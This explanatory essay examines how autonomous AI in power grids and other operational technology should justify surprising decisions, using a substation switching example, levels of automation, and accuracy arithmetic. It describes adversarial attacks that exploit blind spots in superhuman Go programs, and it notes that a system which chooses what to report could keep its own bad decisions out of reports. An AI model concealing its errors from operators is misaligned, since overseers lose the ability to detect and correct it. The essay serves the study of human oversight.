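# When autonomous AI systems in critical infrastructure must justify unexpected decisions

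## What does it mean for an AI system to justify a decision in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the group of systems whose failure would endanger life or basic services, such as electricity, water, gas, transport and digital networks. Computers control much of the equipment in these systems, including dam gates, waterworks pumps and traffic lights. Operational technology (OT) is the engineering term for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology. Here, the operator is the person or control-room team responsible for the running system, and the owner is the firm that owns it.

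Automated systems in operational technology (OT) have opened breakers and closed valves by fixed rules for decades. Few people asked for reasons each time, because an engineer had written the rule and could explain its purpose. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so they can take an action that no engineer specified and no operator foresaw. That action may be better than the human plan, or it may result from an error. Justifying it means giving evidence that it was right, or at least acceptable, given the information available at the time.

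### Where AI sits in operational technology

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, published guidance with seven partner agencies on bringing AI into operational technology (OT). The agencies sort the uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that divides an industrial site's devices and networks into layers, from sensors at the bottom to the business network at the top.

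| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including the operator's screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
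| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of OT and office data together to find threats |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which are trained on text and respond to requests in ordinary language, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from equipment at lower levels. The agencies list both established and potential uses, so the table doesn't show what owners have installed. Still, in most of the uses below level 4, the model watches or advises. A model comes close to moving equipment by itself only at level 1.

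### Controllers, advisers and agents

A learned controller acts on the equipment directly. Many such controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, often in a simulator. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, set out the procedure. At each step *t* the program receives an observation of the state *s*ₜ of its environment and selects an action *a*ₜ. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, with the highest expected total reward over a planning horizon of *H* steps:

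E[ *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*s*_H, *a*_H) ]

In a power grid, the state might consist of line currents and breaker positions, and the reward might drop whenever a line overloads. The finished policy maps situations to actions and contains no stated reasons. Its designers chose the reward, but a policy can score well in a way none of them considered. In real networks, the program usually observes only part of the state, so an action can fit the readings and still be wrong for the grid.

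Advisory models recommend actions but do not carry them out. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied how people supervise machines, made an early distinction between controllers and decision aids in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). A controller uses its internal model of a process to run that process, while a decision aid uses its model to answer the operator's questions and offer advice. He compared the decision aid to an organisation's research staff and the controller to its command staff. Decision aids at that time mostly served work without time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, but engineers were already planning them for nuclear power plants, where time is limited.

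The same software can often either make decisions itself or help a person make them. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes staff of grid, rail and air-traffic companies, describes railways exploring both arrangements. In one, the system monitors trains and tracks, chooses a new schedule and carries it out, and supervisors later review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds. In the other, an AI assistant and a human dispatcher both propose options and check each other's proposals.

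Language-model agents are harder to classify because they can switch quickly between advising and acting. They break a goal into steps and use other software, called tools, to carry them out. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. Rerunning an agent is therefore weak evidence of why it acted as it did the first time. Language models also produce plausible but false statements, and the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

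### Unexpected to whom?

An unexpected decision is an action or recommendation that a competent operator with the same information would not have predicted. This excludes decisions that surprise only a trainee or someone whose screen lacked the relevant reading. But competent operators can still predict different things, so a decision may be unexpected to one and not to another.

*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected a different autopilot mode, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude the crew had selected. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three people watching noticed the change. The aircraft lost height, then speed,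 and struck the seawall.

The automation in this account may have followed its programming throughout. The designers of the throttle logic could have predicted each change of mode. A pilot who had that logic fresh in mind could have predicted them too, which makes the case borderline under the definition above. Sheridan blames the design as well as the training, because logic with enough modes and contingencies may be too much for a busy crew to follow.

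The designer loses this advantage with a learned controller, because nobody wrote the rule that produced the action. A decision that surprises neither the designer nor the local operator can still surprise operators in a neighbouring control room, who may see only a sudden change on a shared line. Mussi and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that relieving an overload can involve several control centres, field teams and neighbouring grid companies. On a dense railway, one local schedule change can spread through the whole traffic flow.

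The mistake to look for in a decision is a reasoning flaw, which is a fault in the inputs, model, objective or inference that makes the decision unsound even if its outcome happens to be good. Surprise alone is not evidence of such a flaw, and ordinary decisions can contain one too.

### An unfamiliar switching action at a substation

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. In a substation, several power lines meet at shared conductors called busbars, and breakers determine which line connects to which busbar. At 19:00 on a hot evening, a fault takes one line out of service. A parallel line picks up its load and carries more current than its rating allows. If nothing changes, automatic protection will disconnect the parallel line at 19:20.

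Grid engineers usually explore remedies for such a problem by hand and check them in a simulator. According to Mussi and colleagues, engineers can change how the grid is connected, shift generation between power stations, limit consumption or use batteries. The operator in the example would normally shift generation. The AI assistant instead recommends splitting the busbars at a substation 40 kilometres away, which nobody on the shift has seen done there. Two lines that have always run from the same bar would then run from separate ones, so power would take a different path and the overloaded line would cool.

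An *explanation* is an account of what caused the system to decide as it did. Here it might be that the system ranked the split above every other option because of the high current on the parallel line and a forecast of falling wind. The explanation is faithful only if those factors actually produced the recommendation, so a plausible story made up afterwards would not be faithful.

A *justification* is evidence that the split is right or acceptable. A simulation might show that every line stays within its limits after the split and would still do so if any one further element failed, which is the usual planning test for a grid. The evidence doesn't have to describe how the assistant works internally, and a different program could supply it.

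The *decision record* is the log of inputs, outputs, model version, time and human actions. It would hold the currents at 19:02, the recommendation, the software version and the operator's approval at 19:06.

Any of these can exist without the others. Suppose the assistant recommended the split because a broken meter reported far too much current. A faithful explanation would include that reading, and an engineer who knew about the meter would see that the recommendation was unsound. The split might still help that evening, but the same fault would lead to a bad recommendation on another. Or suppose nobody can reconstruct why the assistant preferred the split, but the simulation shows every line within its limits. The operator then has a justification without an explanation, and might reasonably go ahead if the simulation can be trusted. A complete log can show who approved what and when,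 but not whether the approval was wise.

### When a justification is due, and to whom

An owner or a regulator can require a justification at three points. An *advance justification* must be accepted before the action goes ahead. A justification during the action is evidence that arrives while the operator can still stop or reverse the action. At the substation, the operator would open the breaker, compare the measured flows with the predicted ones, and close the breaker again if they diverged. An *after-the-fact justification* comes after the action is complete. *Discretion* is permission to act without advance justification, whether or not anyone must account for the action later.

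The time available for scrutiny beforehand depends on the action. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs. Suppose that shifting generation, the familiar remedy, takes 12 minutes and splitting the busbars, an unfamiliar one, takes 2. With a deadline of 19:20, the operator must start shifting generation by 19:08 but can wait until 19:18 to split the busbars. The split allows ten more minutes of scrutiny, but an operator who is still studying it at 19:09 can no longer shift generation in time.

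An adequate justification depends on the audience as much as on the time available. The operator needs enough evidence to accept or refuse the decision within those minutes, and one screen of simulation results may suffice. A regulator, perhaps months later, would want to know whether the owner had good grounds for relying on the system over thousands of decisions, and would need the records to find out. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce, even though regulatory compliance may require one. Members of the public who lost their supply would ask whether the loss was avoidable and who is accountable for it, which they could not learn from a list of currents and model versions.

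Saying that a system "justifies" its decision is shorthand. Software may generate the evidence, but people have to answer for the decision, and it is not always clear which people. Sheridan observes that the cause of an accident is often an unclear mix of an unusual situation, software that wasn't designed for it, and a slight misunderstanding of what the automation was doing. He asks developers for clear guidelines on who holds authority and responsibility.

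### Levels of automation

The best-known scheme for dividing authority between people and machines is the ten levels of automation proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017), Sheridan wrote that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that he and Verplank had never intended them as guidance for design. Most readers know the levels from a 2000 version, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) reprints. Applied to the substation, the levels are as follows.

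| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator finds and carries out a remedy alone |
| 2 | Lists every available remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends the split |
| 5 | Carries out the split if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries out the split unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Carries out the split, then always reports it |
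| 8 | Carries out the split and reports it only if the operator asks |
| 9 | Carries out the split and reports it only if the program selects it for reporting |
| 10 | Carries out the split without any reference to the operator |

From level 5 upwards, the levels differ in whether the system must ask for approval, must report its action or may act without reporting it. At level 5, the system can justify a decision before acting. At level 6, this is possible only if the veto period is long enough for someone to read the justification. From level 7 upwards, the system can justify a decision only during or after the action.

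However, none of the ten levels requires the system to give a reason. At level 5 an operator can approve the split without any evidence, and at level 7 the message "busbars split at 19:06" meets the duty to inform without justifying the decision. Any requirement to justify decisions must therefore be added to whichever level the owner chooses. Levels 8 and 9 are also poorly suited to unexpected decisions. At level 8 the system reports only when asked, and an operator who did not foresee the split has no particular reason to ask about it. At level 9 the system decides what to report, so a fault that produced a bad decision might also keep it out of the reports.

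The scale has changed over time and drawn much criticism. Sheridan's 2014 version has nine levels and drops the one at which the program selects what to report. The 2000 version also recommended that designers choose a level separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The substation assistant could then collect and analyse data without human involvement but still need approval before moving a breaker. Mackeprang and colleagues also relay Dekker and Woods's objection that such lists treat automation as replacing a person in an otherwise unchanged job.

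*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further, calling the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. It proposes aiming for high levels of both. For example, the substation assistant could search thousands of switching combinations and simulate the best of them, far more than a shift team could manage by hand in 20 minutes, and still leave control of the breaker to the operator.

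## Why should a system that is usually right have to give reasons?

Suppose engineers have reviewed a thousand past recommendations from the substation assistant and found 990 of them sound. The assistant now recommends the unfamiliar busbar split. One operator might approve it because of that record, while another might object that nearly all of the thousand recommendations were ordinary, so the record is weak evidence that an unusual one is sound.

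Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have had much the same disagreement, though mostly over decisions that doctors, lenders and judges make about individual people. Only some of their arguments apply to a power grid.

### When something looks wrong

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The profession therefore expects new doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, and drops the requirement as they gain experience. On this view, a good record justifies some freedom from giving reasons.

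Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, find that people expect an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when it would be useful to know whether it was a mistake, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A gambler who wins at roulette doesn't have to explain the bet to the casino, because the casino could do nothing with the answer. But an investor who loses a client's money may well have to explain the decision to the client.

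A decision can be suspect because of its inputs, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. It can also be suspect because of its setting. Company directors could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain even decisions that look proper. Sometimes the output alone is enough to raise suspicion, as in the group's example of an autonomous vehicle that suddenly veers off the road with no traffic or obstacles in sight. That single swerve is good evidence of an error.

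The busbar split also defies expectation, but less strongly, because the operator knows only that other operators don't normally split these busbars, whereas everyone knows that a car should stay on the road. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat their conditions as matters of degree. When the possible harm is serious, less suspicion is needed, and strong suspicion can justify questions about a minor harm. If a bad split could black out a city, even mild surprise would justify asking for an explanation.

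They also say that an explanation should let an observer tell how much a particular input influenced the result, for instance by showing whether changing that input would have changed the decision. At the substation, the operator could ask whether the assistant would still recommend the split if the meter on the overloaded line read ten per cent lower. If the recommendation depends entirely on that meter, it is worth phoning someone to check it.

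One objection is that a duty to explain surprising decisions applies most to the decisions that make the system worth having. An operator who knows fewer remedies would be surprised more often, so the system would have to explain itself more often. Doshi-Velez and colleagues themselves worry that requiring explanations could lead a system to reject good solutions that no one can reduce to a few understandable factors, or lead the person in charge to discard the best option for one that is easier to defend. A duty triggered by surprise can also miss errors that look normal. For example, a broken meter might lead the system to recommend shifting generation, and nobody would ask why because that is the usual remedy.

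A defender can reply that asking for evidence is not the same as refusing the action, and that routine audits can look for the ordinary-looking errors. This is a fair answer where the evidence can arrive in time, but it requires more record-keeping than it appears to. People can usually give some account of a decision later, even without warning, but software keeps only what its designers told it to store, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out. An owner who wants explanations only of the suspicious decisions must still log all of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones will look suspicious.

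### Reliability in place of reasons

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a good enough process can justify trust without any explanation. They write about medicine and call the view computational reliabilism. It rests on four premises:

1. No person can follow a complex algorithm's computation in full, so nobody can confirm a result by retracing it.
2. A second program that displays the first one's workings doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone would have to check the second program too.
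3. People can still establish that an algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.
4. A person is justified in believing a result that comes from a reliable process.

A doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis that nobody can explain if there is evidence that the algorithm behind it is reliable. That evidence comes from outside the computation. Developers compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of some simplification. They also look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed, and ask experts to judge the output. In Durán and Jongsma's example, hospital staff may trust the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates because they have this kind of evidence about it.

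Durán had earlier expressed the idea with a co-author, Formanek, as a comparison of probabilities. If *T* is the event that the next set of results is trustworthy, then

P(*T* | a reliable system produces the results) > P(*T* | an unreliable system has been right so far by luck)

This is a reason to prefer a tested system to a lucky one. But the inequality sets no minimum for either probability, and it applies to the next set of results as a whole. A system that is right 99 times in 100 overall may do much worse on the few recommendations that surprise competent operators, and those are the ones the substation operator needs to know about.

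Medicine offers the reliabilists some support, since doctors prescribed aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept the aspirin case but doubt that it settles much. The way aspirin works does not change, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. People also choose how an algorithm works and could choose differently, which is not true of aspirin.

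Their most damaging objection is that a reliable system can become unreliable without anyone noticing. They imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to diagnose serious cancer more often in a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps diagnosing serious cancer at the old rate. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have done harm, and the overtreatment is hard to spot because the patients recover. Similarly, if a large wind farm connects to a grid after the assistant's training ends, the power flows the assistant learned to expect may no longer occur.

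Repeating the tests can show whether a system is still reliable. Durán and Jongsma already accept that one system's reliability can differ between hospitals, so they could accept that it differs between years. But someone has to notice that a new test is due. An odd recommendation is one of the few prompts an operator gets, and a control room that accepts it without question because it trusts the system's record would miss that prompt.

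Durán and Jongsma also concede that reliability justifies believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it. In one of their cases, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say that they put safety first. Similarly, the operator might be justified in believing that the split will cool the line, but would still have to decide whether that is worth an hour of less secure supply to a hospital.

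Véliz and colleagues answer that belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests, because a recommendation can contain a value judgement. An assistant that ranks the split first has already weighed cost against risk, and the operator cannot see how. For medicine, Durán and Jongsma suggest that the software should rank several suitable treatments and that doctors or software should add the risks of each. The same approach would work at the substation, where it would show the operator her options and their risks even if the ranking stayed opaque.

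People may also trust a reliable system too much. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how dependable a decision aid is, and suggest that transparency might give some protection. Other writers disagree about how much transparency to demand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would keep black-box models out of high-stakes work. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, takes a milder view, arguing that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

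### Checking the result instead of the process

People who depend on a power supply care about what a switching action does to it and care little about how a program chose the action. This suggests that the result needs a justification and the process does not. If an independent check shows that the split is safe, an account of the assistant's reasoning adds nothing to the case for going ahead. If no such check is possible, only a sound process could reassure anyone, and perhaps the owner should not have delegated the decision to a system whose process nobody can inspect.

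American product liability law works partly in this way. Under strict liability, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer reached the design decision. The rule makes manufacturers responsible for inspection and testing because they have the expertise. Under a similar rule, an owner would have a strong motive to test the assistant well but would not have to explain it.

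If the simulator takes its starting values from the same broken meter as the assistant, the check will pass a remedy for an overload that doesn't exist. Using separate measurements for the check helps, but a safe result still settles only whether the operator may go ahead tonight. Whether the owner should keep using the assistant next month depends on why it recommended the split, which somebody has to find out by examining the process.

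Suppose supply falls short and the grid company must disconnect one of two districts. A simulation may show that either choice keeps every line within its limits, but it cannot determine which district should lose power. The people who lose power could reasonably ask why their district was chosen, so there is a good case for having humans set the order of disconnection in advance and delegating only its execution to the software.

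### The same standard as people?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, the law should require explanations from AI systems in the same situations as it does from people. A lower standard would let decision-makers use software to avoid accountability, while a higher one would make developers spend money or sacrifice performance to produce explanations that serve no legal purpose.

One can also argue that people have no right to ask more of machines than of themselves. Durán and Jongsma describe how Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumption that human decisions can be effectively inspected. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own choices afterwards. Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. An experienced grid operator who says that a remedy "felt right" gives little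 explanation either.

Some of the same material supports a stricter standard for machines. Designers can make software store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, and engineers can often rerun it with one input changed. Nobody can do this with an operator's judgement. The law excuses juries from giving reasons partly because public pressure could push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to shield software in this way. A flaw in a model can also recur at every site that uses the model, while an operator's bad habit tends to stay in one control room.

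*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design that would use this advantage. Its example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. An inspector checking whether the robot will follow the safety rules, as a human worker would have to, can ask why it can't go to a certain point. The software tries to plan the journey without carrying it out and, when this fails, reports that the point is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. It can give this reason because the robot's main decisions follow explicit logical rules, and learned models are used only for narrower jobs such as recognising objects. The paper includes worked examples, but the system had not yet been built.

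A stricter standard for the assistant can backfire. If its proposals need a simulation and the operators' usual remedies don't, busy operators will favour the usual remedies even when the assistant has found something better. The simplest solution is to apply the standard to the action, so that any reconfiguration of the substation would need the same simulation whether a person or a program proposed it. Extra requirements for the software, such as complete logs, would then apply where they add little work and don't slow the decision.

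### Deference and its limits in American law

Courts have long dealt with decision-makers who are usually right. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an American government agency must publicly explain a new policy when adopting it. A court that later reviews a particular decision under that policy will usually assume the decision is correct unless someone brings evidence against it. The agency then needs to show only that it did not decide arbitrarily or at random. Similarly, in civil cases, the person who complains must often produce some evidence of a mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to offer an innocent explanation.

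How much explanation is needed also depends on the stakes. A judge can grant or refuse a hearing with little or no explanation, but must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can spot and challenge an error. In a few areas, including employment and housing, a statistical pattern can shift the burden of explanation even where no single decision looks wrong.

An owner could treat an AI system in much the same way. Before installing the system, the owner would fully justify the decision with test results, and the system's ordinary recommendations would then be presumed sound. A recommendation that looked abnormal would lose that presumption, and so would a whole class of recommendations if reviews showed that it went wrong too often.

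The analogy fails on timing. A court usually hears a challenge after the decision, and it can overturn the decision or award compensation. The operator at the substation has until 19:18, and a blackout can't be undone afterward. The presumption would therefore have to yield to weaker evidence than a court would require, at least for actions that are hard to reverse.

### Comply or explain

The "comply or explain" principle from company law is another way to decide which actions need reasons. Many corporate governance codes let a company depart from a provision as long as it explains why. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, proposes the same rule for autonomous systems that take part in running companies. Such a system might have indicators that show green when it has followed the company's policies, and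 it would need to be able to explain any departure from them. The dissertation is about boards of directors and does not consider power stations or waterworks, but the idea is easy to transfer.

If the assistant has to explain only its departures from policy, and it follows policy in 98 recommendations out of 100, the operator has just two explanations to read. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can overload operators and delay their decisions, and that a shorter explanation may be better in an emergency.

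In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built something close to the software needed to give such reasons, for a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program has twenty policies and tries to avoid penalty points for breaking them. Understaffing a shift adds five points plus the number of missing nurses, so one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 5 + (3 − 1) = 7 points. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three. When a user asks why a nurse has a certain shift, a second program works out what would have happened otherwise and checks whether that would have brought penalties. It can then answer that a different assignment would have left the night shift short.

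An explanation in this form suits a control room because an operator who reads "Without the split, protection will disconnect the line at 19:20" knows what would happen if they refused. But the explanation is only as good as the policies and penalties that people have written down. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies an AI agent and lists what it must and must not do. It argues that scattering obligations over many documents makes automatic checking difficult and audits reactive. Few control rooms could apply "comply or explain" without first doing some work of this kind.

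Even with good policies, the principle leaves some unexpected decisions unexplained. The busbar split may break no rule. Every line would stay within its limits, every indicator would show green, and the assistant would not have to explain an action that surprised the whole shift. The owner can close this gap by making unfamiliarity part of the policy, for instance by counting any switching pattern not used at that substation in the past five years as a departure. Someone must then decide what counts as the same pattern. The broken meter also remains a problem, since the indicators would show green whenever the system calculated that it had complied.

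An explanation should not excuse every departure, either. A company may depart from a governance code for good reasons, but no explanation would make it acceptable for the assistant to overload a power line until it sagged onto a road. Merhout and Inclezan make a similar distinction in their scheduler, which can accept an understaffed shift with a penalty but never a shift with no nurses.

### From patients and borrowers to power lines

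A patient or loan applicant is a known person who can ask for reasons and often refuse the result. A decision to split a busbar is not about any particular person, but a few hundred thousand people may depend on it, and none of them can opt out. Arguments about equal treatment are therefore much weaker here, except when the grid company has to ration supply. Because the public cannot consent to each switching action, arguments about personal choice apply instead to the earlier decision to rely on the software, which the public can expect the owner to justify.

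The argument from suspicion applies well to a grid, though some of its conditions are almost always met there. Almost every action on a grid affects other people, and knowing about an error is nearly always useful because the same model will face a similar situation again. When an operator should ask for reasons therefore depends on how strong the suspicion is and how much harm is possible.

Reliability is a weaker substitute for reasons in critical infrastructure than in medicine. Most medical errors harm one patient at a time, and researchers can measure how often they happen. A large grid failure harms many people at once and is so rare that a thousand reviewed recommendations may include nothing like it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems can handle variation represented in their training data, but that infrastructure failures can cascade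 between networks in ways that exceed the assumptions behind the training. A system's good record under normal conditions is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform during such a failure.

But checking the result is easier for a grid than for a patient. Engineers understand how current divides between lines far better than doctors understand many drugs, and a simulator can test a proposed split before anyone moves a breaker. This weakens the main reason for settling for a track record, which is that nothing better is available. However, a simulator can also leave out the connection through which a failure spreads, so the problem that Sharma and Pursiainen describe remains.

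Sharma and Pursiainen would match human involvement to the task. They would let software balance loads by itself, because people can't respond within milliseconds, but would require a person to approve service restoration or reconfiguration, which would include the busbar split. They base this on existing research, standards and European law, and report no trial of the arrangement. They also expect human judgement to deteriorate in a crisis, when stress narrows attention and information piles up. An operator in that state who receives only a recommendation and an approval button has little basis for a decision except the assistant's past record, so the approval rule also needs to include a requirement to show her the simulation.

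## How often is a surprising decision the correct one?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games of the board game Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the second game, in which its 37th move shocked the commentators. Lee spent 15 minutes considering his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), and the commentators later called the move "beautiful" and "creative".

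Two games later, in game four, Lee played a surprising move of his own. AlphaGo found no good answer to move 78 and lost its only game of the match. Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37.

That figure measures how unusual a move is among human players, not whether the move is good. Beginners also play moves that a professional would almost never choose, and most of those moves are bad. Unlike a beginner's mistake, Move 37 came from extensive training and search. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as using one neural network to select moves, another to predict the winner, and a search procedure that used both. AlphaGo first studied thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself, so it could come to prefer moves that those experts avoided.

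But AlphaGo was using the same methods when it lost game four. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program over the experts would have trusted it in that game too. The match is remembered mostly for two moves, and its five games are far too few to show how often the program's surprising moves were sound.

### Blind spots in superhuman programs

Later research deliberately looked for the failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program only on games against KataGo, and it used a copy of KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary then won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level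 of the best humans.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat KataGo does not detect until it is too late. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the ring is captured. An operator who relied on that estimate would therefore have had no warning in time to act.

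More computation helps only up to a point. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often KataGo errs in ordinary play, because they come from games against an opponent built to find its worst positions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Its excellent record was accurate for the games people normally played, which didn't expose the weakness. Storms and equipment faults aren't designed to exploit a grid assistant's weaknesses either, so a 97 per cent failure rate would be a poor forecast for a control room. But a saboteur might look for those weaknesses, and a large enough disturbance can put a grid in conditions its assistant has never encountered.

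Repairing the weakness has proved hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its practice games. The resulting program beat the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
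- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and a defender trained against them. The final defender beat the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games at a lower search setting.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. Ring attacks still worked.

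To a human player, the new attacks look much like the old one and are about as easy to stop. The programs learned to handle the examples they had seen but not the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because each program trains only by playing against itself, so it rarely meets positions it would not create. For an infrastructure owner, this means that a supplier who has fixed one reported error may have left similar errors in place.

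### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the substation assistant is right 99 per cent of the time and the operator 95 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that every decision has two possible actions, exactly one of which is right, and that the assistant and the operator make mistakes independently. A recommendation is then surprising when the operator would have chosen the other action.

Over 10,000 decisions, the assistant is right and the operator wrong in 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495 cases. The operator is right and the assistant wrong in 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 95 cases. They disagree in 590 cases (5.9 per cent), and the assistant is right in 495 of those, about 84 per cent.

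So the chance that the assistant is wrong rises from 1 in 100 overall to about 1 in 6 when it surprises the operator. It is still the better bet. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *h* the human's, the odds that the assistant is right in a disagreement are

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)]

which here is 99 ÷ 19, or about 5 to 1. The odds are even when the two are equally accurate, however accurate that is. The assistant's own record is therefore only half of what the operator needs to know, because the odds depend just as much on her own.

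Disagreements are also a good place to look for errors. Of the 100 mistakes the assistant makes in 10,000 decisions, 95 are among the 590 disagreements. An owner who reviews only those 590 cases checks 6 per cent of the decisions and could catch 95 per cent of the assistant's mistakes. The review misses the other five because the operator makes the same mistakes.

With these figures, a review helps only if the reviewer is right in more than 84 per cent of disagreements with the assistant. If the operator always follows the assistant, 100 wrong actions go ahead. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she stops 95 mistakes but also rejects 495 correct decisions, so 500 wrong actions go ahead. A reviewer who is right in 90 per cent of disagreements reduces the total to 64, but one who is right in only 75 per cent raises it to about 153, which is worse than no review.

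### Unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a severe storm puts the grid in conditions unlike those in the assistant's training data, and the assistant's accuracy falls to 80 per cent while the operator's stays at 95. When they disagree, the odds that the assistant is right are now 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent, so the operator should usually overrule it.

The storm probably impairs the operator's judgement. If her accuracy falls to 85 per cent, the assistant is right in about 41 per cent of disagreements, which is close to a coin toss. Neither opinion is then very reliable, and the money is better spent on a separate check of the action.

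An average over all conditions hides the change. Suppose 2 per cent of decisions are made during storms of the first kind, where only the assistant gets worse. Over the whole year the assistant is right in 79 per cent of disagreements, so an operator who knows that figure might reasonably tend to defer to the assistant. During those storms it is right in only 17 per cent, and deferring would be a serious mistake. The storms account for 29 per cent of all the disagreements in which the assistant is wrong.

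The assistant and the operator disagree on 5.9 per cent of decisions in normal conditions and 23 per cent in the storm. A sudden run of disagreements should therefore make the operator more suspicious than a single one would, because it suggests that conditions have changed, even if she can't say which recommendation is wrong.

### When both make the same mistake

It is optimistic to assume that the assistant and the operator make errors independently, because they may read the same broken meter or rely on the same wind forecast. An operator who has worked with the assistant for years may also have picked up its habits. The table shows how the figures for 10,000 decisions change when the operator also makes some of the assistant's errors.

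| Assumption | Disagreements | Assistant right in | Assistant's errors that appear as disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 99%, operator 95%, independent errors | 590 | 84% | 95% |
| Same accuracy, operator shares half of the assistant's errors | 500 | 90% | 50% |
| Same accuracy, operator shares nine-tenths of them | 420 | 98% | 10% |
| Assistant 80%, operator 95%, independent errors | 2,300 | 17% | 95% |
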